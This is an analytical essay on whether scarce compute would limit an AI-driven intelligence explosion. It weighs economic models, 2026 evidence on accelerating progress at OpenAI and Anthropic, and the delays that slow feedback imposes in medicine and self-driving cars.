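Better evidence would have to come from experiments. Ho and Whitfill suggest giving research teams randomly chosen compute budgets and measuring how much less the teams with small budgets discover. They also want to test how often methods developed in small training runs keep their advantage in large ones, and how much of past progress came from better data. Only a few companies could afford the largest tests. Cunningham and colleagues suggest cheaper alternatives, such as using AI agents as the researchers, or asking managers how much more they would achieve with twice the staff, twice the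 compute, or both.

### Reasons to doubt the ceiling

Davidson's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Forethought, 2025) argues that economists' estimates are a poor guide to AI research. The estimates often come from settings where the ratio of labour to capital varies only about twofold. AI could multiply research labour a thousandfold or more, and nobody has tested the formula over such a range.

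The estimates also count workers without considering how able or fast they are. Davidson cites a survey that asked eight AI researchers how much faster a company would progress if all its staff were as good as its best employee than if all were of median ability. Their median guess was six times faster. Eight guesses are weak evidence, but if they are about right, replacing median staff with the best existing people would speed up progress about as much as the 5.7-fold ceiling would allow for AI researchers of any number and any ability.

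Davidson also notes that estimates over longer periods find weaker bottlenecks. A factory that suddenly gets twice as many workers can't use them well, but over several years its owners can redesign production around them. AI systems that do research and think quickly might reorganise their own work in days or weeks. They could stop failing experiments early, design more informative ones and make all their code run faster. Some improvements, such as better tools for a finished model, may need few large experiments. This argument is plausible, though finding the best new ways of working would also take some experiments.

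Davidson concludes that ρ most likely lies between −0.2 and 0, and that the early stages of an explosion would look much the same anywhere in this range. That is true for the first tenfold increase in labour, but a thousandfold increase makes progress 32 times faster at ρ = 0 and only 10 times faster at ρ = −0.2. Davidson estimates a 10–40% chance that software alone would multiply effective training compute by 100,000 in under a year.

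The formula also fits the past badly. Between 2012 and 2025, the compute available for AI experiments grew about 100 million times, while the number of people doing the research grew perhaps a thousandfold. If the two inputs had mattered equally in 2012 and ρ was −0.4, labour would have been so scarce relative to compute by 2025 that a 1% increase in compute would have sped up progress by only about 0.01%. Companies would have had little reason to spend more than about 1% of their research budgets on compute, but OpenAI was spending more on compute than on salaries.

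This is good evidence against a low σ for total compute. It doesn't affect the version based on near-frontier experiments, because the number of such experiments that companies can run has not grown in the same way. Davidson answers that this number has fallen over the past decade, because training runs grew faster than the world's supply of AI compute, yet software progress did not slow down. But the number of researchers also rose over that period, which may have hidden the effect.

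Losing researchers could slow AI progress greatly even if adding more would soon stop helping. Chan and colleagues offer a thought experiment that suggests ten times more labour would make progress much faster, because progress would surely be much slower with a tenth as many researchers, or if today's researchers worked a tenth as fast. But at ρ = −0.4, cutting labour to a tenth slows progress to about a quarter of its present pace, while multiplying labour by ten speeds it up only 2.4 times.

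### Making experiments cheaper

The ceiling assumes that a fixed stock of chips can run only a fixed number of experiments. But better software makes experiments cheaper too. If efficiency doubles, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers and also train twice as many test models of a given ability. Including both effects in the growth formula gives

dA/dt = A^(1−β) · F(A·K, A·L)^λ

where *F* is the constant-elasticity function, *K* is the compute used for experiments and *L* the compute used to run AI researchers. Doubling both inputs doubles *F* whatever the value of σ, so *A* can be taken outside it:

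dA/dt = A^(1−β+λ) · F(K, L)^λ

With *K* and *L* fixed, growth accelerates whenever λ is greater than β, or *r* is greater than 1. The ceiling disappears, even if labour and experiments can't replace each other at all.

This result requires the two kinds of efficiency to improve together. Training a test model and running a finished one are different computations, and if σ is below 1, whichever improves more slowly will hold the other back.

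The answer also depends on how large research experiments need to be. A company that becomes twice as efficient will usually want to train a more capable model with its largest run. Its test models then have to become more capable too to stay close to the frontier, so the company can run only as many useful experiments as before. It could avoid this by keeping its models at the same level of ability for a while and steadily reducing the compute needed for that level. This would give it a larger AI workforce, but the individual AIs would be no more capable.

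Researchers can also learn about large models from small ones. They train a series of models of increasing size and plot each one's pretraining loss, its average error in predicting unseen text, against the compute used to train it. On logarithmic axes the points often fall close to a smooth line, which they extend to predict the loss of larger models. If tests that use a thousandth of the compute of a full-size test are good enough, a company can run a thousand of them with the compute needed for one full-size test.

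But Whitfill and Wu show that such a constant advantage doesn't change the condition for an explosion. If tests always have to be a thousandth of the size of the largest run, they still grow in proportion to it. To avoid this, researchers would have to learn to predict how large models will perform from tests at ever smaller fractions of their size, which is hardest for methods whose benefits appear only in large models.

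### Algorithms that pay off only at large scale

An earlier study estimated that language-model training became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to find out where this gain came from. They took a small model of modern design, replaced one component at a time with an older version, and measured how much more compute the model needed to reach the same accuracy. Most changes made less than a twofold difference. Multiplying the separate gains gave a 21.7-fold improvement, but testing the improvements together showed a gain of only 7.9-fold.

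Gundlach and colleagues then compared two designs at several sizes: the transformer, introduced in 2017 and used in nearly all current language models, and the LSTM, an older network that processes text one token after another. To reach a modest level of accuracy, the LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer, and to reach a higher level it needed 29 times as much. Extending these trends to the amount of compute that a typical notable model used in 2023, they estimated that the switch to transformers had improved efficiency about 350-fold.

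A second change, DeepMind's 2022 rule for balancing a model's size against its training data, added a factor of 3.7. On a logarithmic scale, these two changes make up 88% of the 3,360-fold improvement the study could account for. Both help far more in large training runs than in small ones.

Much of what looks like progress in software may have come from having more compute, which is the most serious problem for anyone expecting an intelligence explosion on fixed hardware. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate this with an extreme case in which a model's capability is min(A, T) × T, where *A* is the quality of its algorithms and *T* is training compute. Better algorithms help only until *A* reaches *T*, after which further discoveries have no effect without more chips.

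Scale also makes such methods harder to find. A method that looks only slightly better, or even worse, in small tests may perform best in a large run, so AI researchers limited to small experiments could discard it.

The evidence has gaps, however. The models in the study had at most 29 million adjustable numbers, a tiny fraction of a leading model's size, and the 350-fold figure depends heavily on how far the measured trends continue. The study stops in 2023, so it leaves out most of what companies have since learned about training models to reason. It also includes no tests of its own on better training data.

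The comparison of LSTMs and transformers also gives some support to the other side. The gap between them was already widening at sizes that a university can afford, so a researcher could have predicted from the trends across several small sizes that transformers would win at scale. Hindsight made this easier, since the team knew which two designs to compare, but AI systems doing research could run the same check on thousands of candidates.

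Cunningham and colleagues add that companies may have found methods suited to large runs because they were planning large runs. If compute stopped growing, AI could look for methods that make better use of small runs, as academic laboratories already do to some extent. Nobody knows how many such methods exist. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that progress at small scale has been 1.5-fold a year, compared with 2.5-fold at the frontier.

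### The months needed to train a new model

Training a leading model takes about three months, which would cause a delay even if experiments used no compute. If every generation of AI took that long to train, each improvement would have to be much larger than the last for progress to accelerate.

Faster progress makes shorter runs worthwhile, though. A company that wants the best model by a certain date can start early and train for longer, or start late with better methods. If software efficiency grows at a continuous rate *g* and the number of chips is fixed, the effective compute in the finished model is greatest when the run lasts 1/*g*. That is about eleven months if efficiency triples every year, and about one month if progress is ten times faster. The training delay would therefore shrink by roughly the same factor as progress sped up, provided that the new methods worked as well in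 short runs as in long ones.

A tenfold gain in training efficiency can shorten a three-month run to nine days or put ten times as much effective compute into a three-month run, but it can't do both. A company that keeps shortening its runs gives up some of the improvement it could have made in each generation. Runs also can't become arbitrarily short, because training consists of many updates that have to happen in order.

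Companies can avoid some of the wait by improving a model they already have, because reinforcement learning and other later training can add abilities without repeating pretraining. OpenAI did this partway through its Navier–Stokes run. It is unclear how many times a company can do this before it needs a new model. The wait would probably slow an explosion, but it looks easier to get around than a need for large experiments would be.

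### Estimates from September 2026

Cunningham and colleagues avoid choosing a value for σ. They ask how much research effort increases when AI becomes slightly more capable, a quantity that already reflects any shortage of compute. Progress sustains its own acceleration if

r × (gain in research effort per unit of capability) × (gain in capability per unit of software efficiency) > 1

They set *r* at 1, because software efficiency and the inputs to research had both been roughly tripling every year. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many benchmarks, and put the third quantity at 6.5. The condition is then met if one more point on the index, the difference between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8, raises research effort by more than 1/6.5, or about 15%.

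The actual gain seems to have been smaller. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when it was unclear whether AI helped programmers at all. Anthropic's staff have since reported that AI makes them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, compounded. Cunningham and colleagues think the staff's figure is very likely too high, so the true gain per point was probably even lower, though it has been rising.

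The 15% threshold is very uncertain because it depends on the rate of software progress. The same paper lists published estimates ranging from 1.5-fold a year, for small training runs, to tenfold, for all improvements together. If nothing else changed, a tenfold rate would raise *r* to about 2.1 and lower the threshold to 7%, which a gain of 9% a point would exceed. A 1.5-fold rate would raise the threshold to about 42%.

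Passing the threshold also wouldn't guarantee a long explosion, because AI may be good at improving only some parts of the training process. If a piece of code already runs at half its maximum possible speed, AI can at most double its speed. Cunningham and colleagues expect such limits to produce growth spurts that stall when the easy parts are finished. They cite a test in which AI agents tried to speed up the training of a small language model. The agents found improvements cheaply at first, but their results levelled off after a few thousand dollars of spending per run, while spending on human researchers kept producing gains for longer.

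Chan and colleagues, who include Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and researchers from OpenAI and Anthropic, call the evidence on compute mixed. They accept that the limited data rule out a software explosion if useful experiments must grow in proportion to the largest training runs, but they don't think anyone has shown that experiments must grow this way. They also think AI's contribution to research is still below the level needed for an explosion but probably approaching it.

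To settle the question, outsiders would need to know how companies divide research spending between staff, experiments and running AI researchers. That division is changing quickly. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months, so estimates based on its 2024 budget may already be badly out of date.

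## What measurements of AI progress in 2026 show

In 2026, AI was already doing much of the work at the leading companies, so progress should have accelerated that year if AI can speed up AI research even when compute is scarce. Several measurements from that autumn show faster progress, but they differ greatly on how much faster, and none comes from a company whose compute had stopped growing.

### A sharp fall in OpenAI's pretraining loss

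AI companies rarely publish their models' pretraining loss, because it shows competitors how much progress they have made. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the pretraining loss of 13 OpenAI models, beginning with GPT-3.5 in 2022, in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. He wanted developers to use loss as a basis for shared safety limits.

Researchers measure a model's loss on text it hasn't trained on. They take the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model assigned to each token that came next, then average the results, as Raschka (2026) explains in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*. A model that gave every correct token a probability of one half would have a loss of 0.69. OpenAI's test text is a fixed sample of its own private code. Lockwood's *GPT 4.5* reports that the team behind GPT-4.5, released in 2025, already considered the company's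 code its best test set, so OpenAI probably didn't choose this test to make its 2026 models look better.

METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that evaluates advanced AI, fitted two joined straight lines to OpenAI's record of pretraining loss. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) reports that loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. The typical probability the models gave to the correct token therefore rose by about 2% a year before the break and 17% a year after it. On the fitted lines, loss fell more in the six months after the break than in the three years before. The ratio depends on how one fits the lines, and Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) gives METR's range as four to ten.

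The contrast is partly due to how little progress there was earlier. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar losses despite being almost three years apart, and that pretraining began to improve again only with GPT-5.3. Mowshowitz also warns that OpenAI changed how it splits text into tokens when it introduced GPT-4o in 2024. Longer tokens are usually harder to predict, so without a correction the change could have hidden some progress. That would make the earlier line too flat, but it wouldn't produce a steep fall in 2026.

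Toby Ord worries that the curve's shape is an artefact of measurement, and OpenAI admits that its test set is small. Because every model is tested on the same text, a small sample matters less for comparing models than for measuring any one of them. The bigger risk is that the sample is unlike the text most people care about.

Anthropic published its own loss curve on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), a post by its chief science officer. According to Techkoll, METR thinks Anthropic's loss also fell faster in 2026, but the change is less clear than OpenAI's, partly because Anthropic's loss was already falling before 2026 while OpenAI's was nearly flat. The companies test on different text, so their curves are not directly comparable.

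### Why broader measures show no break in 2026

Neither the Epoch Capabilities Index nor METR's own index changed pace when another measure of progress changed sevenfold, although a change that large might be expected to affect them. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) used METR's index to track public models.

Pretraining loss doesn't capture the gains from reinforcement learning. Kaplan writes that large-scale reinforcement learning brought big gains in capability with almost no change in loss. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares two OpenAI models with roughly the same loss. GPT-4o had a capability score of 127, while the reasoning model o3 had a score of 149.

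On 5 December three METR researchers suggested a more specific explanation. Models also differ in how well they use a long answer, so a model that reasons over many tokens can do better on benchmarks without predicting each token better. The researchers hypothesize that the balance between these two kinds of progress has shifted over time at OpenAI. This would require gains from longer reasoning to have slowed at about the time pretraining picked up, which would be something of a coincidence.

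Limiting every model to a short answer could test the idea. If the idea is right, progress should then speed up in early 2026, as it did for loss. The arrival of reasoning models in 2024 offers a partial precedent. Epoch AI found that progress sped up around that time on three of four capability measures. Progress on the fourth, which allows only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, followed a single straight line.

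The loss record is good evidence that OpenAI's pretraining improved quickly in 2026, but it doesn't mean the company's finished models improved seven times faster.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

The most detailed evidence about finished models comes from Anthropic. A METR team equivalent to two and a half full-time staff studied the company from 12 August to 29 October. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), the team examined performance data for released and unreleased models, training compute, staffing and employee surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees. Anthropic could remove confidential material before publication, and METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that the company removed most of the evidence the team found most informative.

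The main public figure comes from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) reports that scores have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other ways of analysing the data gave results from 1.1 to 2.9. METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but said that 1.3 or three times as fast wouldn't be surprising.

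The estimate drops to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports METR's two possible reasons, which are that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low or that the company may tune its models less closely to benchmarks than others do. The choice of tasks also affects measured progress. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd's best guess is that Anthropic's index contains more coding and agent tasks, while progress in mathematics has more influence on Epoch AI's index.

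It is also unclear whether Anthropic had a single jump or a lasting increase in speed, which would keep adding to the gain. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that the public models alone fit a jump with Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 and an otherwise unchanged pace, but that this explanation is hard to maintain once the unreleased models are included. However, when the pseudonymous dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, had an AI model redraw METR's chart, a jump followed by a pace 1.63 times the earlier one also fitted well.

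METR's best guess is that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. By that estimate, if Anthropic's pace has doubled, it would be about 1.2 times the old pace without AI's help. METR had no decisive evidence for this share, and Anthropic's staff disagreed about it. METR was more confident that faster growth in training compute hadn't caused the acceleration.

Anthropic's estimate was similar, though its public wording sounded more modest. In August it reported a significant speed-up from AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version of the same document gave a central estimate just below 2, and that METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators.

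METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. This finding is the most relevant to the compute limit, but Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, so outsiders can't check how METR accounted for scarce experiments.

### How much of the research AI leads

Anthropic reported in August 2026 that AI completed 26% of the company's internal research and development work with only high-level supervision, up from 1% five months earlier. The following month, OpenAI reported that its systems routinely completed research tasks that would take its staff days. Chan and colleagues cite both reports as evidence that AI is rapidly automating research and development.

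Anthropic's engineers each merge eight times as much code as they did in 2021–2025, but Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* warns that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it measures lines of code and not their quality. The company also tests how much each new model can speed up a piece of training code, a task with an easily measured result. Claude Opus 4 made the code about three times faster in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster in April 2026, according to Tom's Hardware.

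Researchers who produce eight times as much code don't necessarily produce eight times as much research. If writing code took a third of a researcher's time and became eight times faster, the same mix of work would go only 1.4 times faster, by Amdahl's law. But researchers can change the mix, for instance by writing tools that once weren't worth the effort. Thomas Kwa argues in METR's *Notes* that, under standard economic assumptions, the eightfold increase in code implies that coding agents have more than doubled individual researchers' productivity.

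Some Anthropic staff gave much higher estimates, up to twelvefold, in informal polls in October. METR gave these answers little weight because the staff hadn't thought about them for long. It also found that AI had not yet independently carried out any major, high-impact model-training task.

### Competing explanations

If AI assistance caused the speed-up, progress should keep accelerating as models improve, most of all at companies whose researchers use the strongest unreleased models. Each unit of training compute should also yield more capability than before. The timing only partly fits this explanation. Anthropic's pace changed around October 2025, but about five months later AI was still doing only 1% of the company's research work with light supervision. AI can speed up research without leading it, but the low share supports METR's view that other factors contributed to the gains in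 late 2025.

A backlog of human research may better explain OpenAI's sudden fall in loss. *gw's Shortform* (2026) points out that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years. It also notes that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described a model from around March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition at once. On this view, OpenAI fixed its problems with large runs, applied its accumulated ideas, and then trained bigger models on chips it already had. If so, the fall should slow once the backlog is used up, and companies without a backlog should show a smaller break in trend. Anthropic's steadier curve fits the second prediction.

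Late adoption of a known method might explain Anthropic's faster progress, though a backlog at OpenAI can't. In late 2026, the pseudonymous nostalgebraist observed in the running thread *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024) that OpenAI's progress on the Epoch Capabilities Index roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, and that Anthropic's did the same about a year later. Anthropic might simply have started large-scale reinforcement learning later. If so, its progress should speed up once and then continue at a steady rate, whereas AI assistance should make it keep accelerating. Neither company has many data points since its speedup, so the public data can't yet distinguish these explanations.

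Larger training runs also lower loss without any new ideas. The usual relationship is

L = E + a · C^(−b)

where *L* is loss, *C* is training compute, *E* is the part of the loss that no amount of compute removes, and *a* and *b* are positive constants. If compute grows by the same factor every year, loss falls by less each year. A sevenfold acceleration therefore requires a jump in compute, better methods or both. If larger runs explain everything, OpenAI's models should fall on one smooth curve when plotted against training compute. Raschka asked for that plot, but OpenAI's chart shows only dates.

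Better training data may also explain the 2026 break. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Dwarkesh Patel and Jerry Han (2026) trained small models on different combinations of public training methods and datasets from each year between 2019 and 2025. Newer data made training 12 times more efficient, and newer model designs and training methods made it 3.7 times more efficient. Together, these gains amount to about 1.9-fold a year. The largest runs used only 10¹⁹ operations, and Patel and Han warn that careful filtering may matter less for large models, which have more capacity to learn from worse text. If better data caused the 2026 break, retraining an older design on the new data should reproduce most of the break.

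This explanation also overlaps with AI assistance, because AI agents can run the many trials needed to choose good data.

Finally, OpenAI's test may favour models that trained on more code. Companies have worked hard on coding agents, and developers routinely choose how much code to include in pretraining. If this explains the break, it should be much weaker on novels, history or medical writing. OpenAI could check this with little compute by running its stored models on other text they haven't seen.

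Several of these causes could have acted together. A backlog and larger runs explain the suddenness of OpenAI's break better than AI assistance does, since AI help should build up gradually. The case for AI assistance is stronger at Anthropic because METR saw the compute figures and ruled out faster growth in training compute, though the public has to rely on METR's account for much of that case.

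### Why faster progress doesn't reveal the compute limit

*Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025) defines effective compute to include gains from both larger training runs and better methods. If a new model uses twice the compute and its methods are twice as efficient, effective compute rises fourfold. The total doesn't show how much came from each source.

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, uses a doubling in the rate of overall progress to estimate how much help researchers must be getting. Part of normal progress comes from growth in training compute. If that part stays the same, software has to improve perhaps 2.5 to 3 times as fast to double the total. Cotra widens this range to 2 to 3 times to allow for uncertainty about the size of the speed-up and how much of it is due to AI.

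Researchers also need compute for experiments. Cotra assumes that labour and experiments matter equally and that the elasticity of substitution between them, σ, is 1. The gain in labour must then be the square of the gain in software progress, so a two- to threefold gain in software progress requires about a four- to ninefold gain in labour. Cotra raises this to perhaps tenfold because faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner. That estimate is close to the twelvefold gain some staff reported, but this only weakly supports the model because the staff's answers were so casual.

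The same doubling is also consistent with compute being a tighter limit. If σ is 0.71, one of the values in the last section's table, doubling the pace of software progress takes about five times the labour instead of four. Estimates from Anthropic's staff have ranged from about four to twelve times, which is too wide a range to distinguish the two cases. The difference would be much clearer at triple the pace, which would take 22 times the labour instead of nine. If σ is 0.71, no amount of labour could raise the pace sixfold, because the speedup is capped at about 5.7 times.

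Those calculations hold research compute fixed, but it was growing. In the same formula, doubling compute doubles the ceiling, so a company can speed up for years without reaching a ceiling that would soon have stopped it if its chip supply had stayed fixed. METR found that growth in training compute hadn't sped up, but the growth still matters because even a steady rate keeps raising the ceiling.

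The speed-up counts against the most pessimistic view, which holds that experiments already limit progress so tightly that extra research labour adds nothing. If METR is right about AI's share, AI labour has added something, perhaps partly by getting more experiments out of the same chips. That would also be possible with a fixed supply of chips, but nobody knows how far it can go.

A company could separate these effects by taking its best training method from each quarter of the past three years and using each one to train a model with the same amount of compute. Differences between the models would come from methods and data alone. Repeating this with several amounts of compute would show whether the gains depend on ever larger training runs.

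Even then, it would be unclear how much compute the researchers needed to discover the methods. To find out, companies would have to record how many experiments they ran, how large these were, and how much human and AI labour went into them. A delayed data centre could provide a natural experiment. If a team's compute stopped growing for six months while its AI agents kept improving, its rate of discovery would show how well the agents made up for the missing chips.

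Chan and colleagues want governments to require leading companies to report how they divide research spending, how much research they have automated and how fast their models are improving. Anthropic has already given METR some of this information, namely data on pretraining, reinforcement learning and the training compute used for each. But in the public version, Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative.

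## Waiting for outcomes, and ways to shorten the wait

An AI company can usually tell within days whether a change to its software helped. Chan and colleagues contrast this with fields such as biology, where progress may depend on real-world feedback that is slower, noisier or more expensive.

Researchers commonly wait for outcomes for three reasons. The process may be slow, as when a tumour takes years to grow. The event may be rare, so researchers need many trials to see it even once. Or each test may depend on the result of the one before. More money and equipment help a lot with rare events, somewhat with tests that depend on one another, and hardly at all with slow processes. How much an advanced AI could speed up a field therefore depends on which of these causes the delay.

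### Slow processes

Researchers in Sweden tested whether AI could help radiologists read mammograms (breast X-rays). Between April 2021 and December 2022, they randomly assigned almost 106,000 women to two groups. In the control group, two radiologists read each scan. In the other group, an AI system decided whether one or two radiologists should read each scan, and it marked suspicious areas. The final results came out in January 2026, in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026).

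| Result | Time needed after the scan | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologists' reading workload | none | 44% lower | – |
| Cancers found at screening | weeks | 6.4 per 1,000 women | 5.0 per 1,000 women |
| Cancers found between screenings | about two years | 1.55 per 1,000 women | 1.76 per 1,000 women |
| Deaths from breast cancer | many years | unknown | unknown |

The reduction in workload was obvious immediately, and the increase in cancers detected appeared soon afterwards. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) describes an interim analysis of the first 80,033 women, in which radiologists found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.1 without it. That difference could have been due to chance. When all the women were included, the difference was larger and clearly statistically significant.

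Even if the AI finds more cancers, it might be picking up harmless tumours while missing dangerous ones. To check, the researchers counted interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between one screening and the next. Swedish women are invited to screening every 1.5 to 2 years, according to The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening*, so the researchers could not finish the count until about two years after the last woman's scan.

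The rates in the table correspond to about 82 women with interval cancers in the AI group and 93 in the control group. Even a trial of this size was too small to show which method was better on this measure. The true rate with AI could be anywhere from 35% lower to 18% higher. This narrowly met the researchers' goal of showing that AI-supported reading was no more than 20% worse. A trial ten times larger would have given a more precise answer, but the cancers would have taken just as long to appear.

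Gommers and colleagues also report that screening caught 80.5% of cancers with AI and 73.8% without it. They could not calculate these shares on the day of screening because they first had to know how many cancers the radiologists had missed. With AI, the share is 6.4 / (6.4 + 1.55), where 1.55 is the rate of missed cancers, which took two years to measure.

Nobody yet knows whether reading mammograms with AI saves lives, because the trial didn't measure deaths. An earlier Swedish trial, which tested mammography itself, began in 1977 and first reported fewer breast-cancer deaths in 1985. When technology is changing fast, newer systems may also replace the one being tested before such results arrive. By January 2026 the system in the AI trial was at least four years old, and there was still very little evidence on its successors.

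Greater intelligence can't make a tumour grow faster, but a different experiment might have avoided part of the delay. For example, if every woman had had an MRI scan straight after her mammogram, researchers could have learned within weeks about many of the tumours that the radiologists had missed. This would have been expensive, and MRI also finds small tumours that might never cause any harm, so the researchers would have been answering a slightly different question.

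### Rare events

A record with no accidents may mean that a system is safe, or only that nobody has watched it for long enough. Statisticians have a simple way to work out how much a clean record proves. If each trial has a probability *p* of going wrong, the chance that *n* independent trials all go well is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on *p* is the value at which a clean record this long would have only a 5% chance of occurring:

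(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*, so

p ≈ 3/n

By the rule of three, if 3,000 people take a drug and none of them dies of it, the true risk of death could still be as high as one in 1,000.

About 1.2 people die on American roads for every 100 million miles driven. To show with 95% confidence that a driverless car is no more deadly, it would have to drive 250 million miles without a death, roughly as far as one person typically drives in 20,000 years. In a similar calculation in 2016, Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the research organisation RAND found that 100 test cars, driving day and night at an average of 25 miles an hour, would need twelve and a half years to show this.

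By the end of June 2026, Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, had covered 271.3 million miles without a human driver, and its cars had been in two fatal crashes. In January 2025 a speeding car in San Francisco hit a line of stopped vehicles that included an empty Waymo, and one person died. In September 2025 a motorcyclist died after running into the back of a Waymo in Tempe, Arizona. Both count because Waymo's comparisons include every crash its cars are in, whoever caused it. If there had been no fatal crashes, the rule of three would put the upper bound at 1.1 per 100 million miles, just under the national rate. Two fatal crashes change the formula from 3/*n* to 6.3/*n*, which raises the bound to about 2.3 per 100 million miles.

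This comparison is rough in other ways. The national figure includes freeways and country roads, while Waymo's comparisons with human drivers cover only city streets. It also counts deaths, while Waymo counts cars involved in crashes. The unit can make a large difference. American police recorded 5.9 million crashes involving 10.5 million vehicles in 2022, so counting crashes per mile makes human drivers look much safer than counting crashed vehicles per mile. Waymo says it hasn't driven enough to draw statistical conclusions about deaths.

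The evidence is already strong for less severe crashes. Waymo's cars were in about three crashes that caused a serious injury or a death, while human drivers covering the same distance in the same areas would have been in about 58. For crashes with any reported injury, the figures were about 180 and 1,020. If driverless cars and human drivers have the same ratio of deaths to serious injuries, Waymo's cars are far less likely to kill people. The same ratio is a plausible assumption, but a driverless car might make fewer mistakes overall and still make a few very bad ones.

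Running more trials at once shortens the wait for rare events, though not for slow processes. In its June 2026 analysis, Waymo (2026) put its fleet's total at more than 220 million miles by the end of March. The fleet was adding about 50 million miles a quarter, and at that pace it covers the 275 million miles in the RAND calculation in about 16 months. To establish the stronger claim that its cars cause deaths at a fifth of the national rate, Waymo would need 1.25 billion miles without a death, which is about five years away at the present pace.

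A company can't put a million untested self-driving cars on the road to find out in a week whether they are safe. In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, Ajeya Cotra and the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan discuss this as one way the outside world slows AI down. Developers have to wait for data, and people may also be reluctant to test a system that still has bugs. Narayanan adds that the harm errors cause explains much of where AI agents do and don't work well. A company can let millions of people try a research tool at once because a bad summary wastes only a few minutes, but it has to expand a self-driving service slowly because a driving error can kill people.

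Rapid improvement makes the problem worse. Waymo pools miles from many versions of its software because separating them would leave too few for each version. If an AI rewrote the driving software every week, almost none of the recorded miles would come from the version on the road. The developers would have to argue that each new version was at least as safe as the last, and they would need some other kind of test to do so.

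### Tests that depend on one another

Running tests side by side helps when researchers can list in advance what they want to try. Take a chemist looking for the right setting among a million, where each test reveals whether the right one is higher or lower. Testing one setting at a time halves the range each round, so the search takes 20 rounds. With *m* tests in each round, the range shrinks by a factor of *m* + 1, and the number of rounds is

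log(1,000,000) / log(m + 1)

With 999 tests at a time, two rounds are enough. The chemist needs about a thousand times as much equipment to finish in a tenth of the time, which may be well worth it if each round takes a month.

Running tests in parallel helps less when the results of one round determine what to test in the next. To improve an enzyme, biologists often make many random variants, keep the best, and use it as the starting point for more variants. If the variants' performance follows a bell curve, the best of 1,000 is on average 3.2 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of a million is 4.9 above it. Running a thousand times as many tests therefore increases the gain from a round by only about half. Two rounds of 1,000 would gain about 6.5 standard deviations, more than a single round of a million, if the second batch varied as much as the first.

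Chan and colleagues raise a similar concern about AI research: a company with millions of AI researchers might struggle to divide the most valuable work among them. Better predictions can partly solve this problem. If a model can predict which combinations of changes will improve the enzyme, researchers can skip the intermediate variants and test the combinations directly. But the model first needs results to learn from.

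### Early indicators

The most common way to shorten a wait is to measure a proxy that responds sooner. But a proxy can predict an outcome very well and still be useless for judging treatments. For example, dyeing grey hair doesn't make anyone live longer, even though grey hair predicts death.

In 1989 the statistician Ross Prentice set out what a proxy must satisfy to stand in for the real outcome in a trial. The main condition is

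P(outcome | proxy, treatment) = P(outcome | proxy)

Once researchers know a patient's proxy value, knowing which treatment the patient received should not help them predict the outcome any better. This condition fails if the treatment also affects the outcome in ways that don't involve the proxy.

That same year, the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) showed what can go wrong. Heart-attack survivors who have many extra heartbeats are more likely to die suddenly, so doctors were prescribing drugs to suppress the extra beats. The researchers first gave each patient a drug and kept only those whose extra beats it suppressed. They then randomly assigned these patients to stay on the drug or switch to a placebo.

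After an average of ten months, 63 of the 755 patients taking encainide or flecainide, two of the drugs tested, had died, compared with 26 of 743 in the placebo group. The drugs had reduced these patients' extra heartbeats, the proxy, but more than doubled their risk of death. Both drugs slow the electrical signals that make the heart contract, which can set off a fatal rhythm in a damaged heart.

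Cardiologists already knew that these drugs could cause dangerous rhythms in some patients. They didn't know whether that harm outweighed the benefit in this group, and nobody, including an advanced AI, could have worked that out without good measurements of both.

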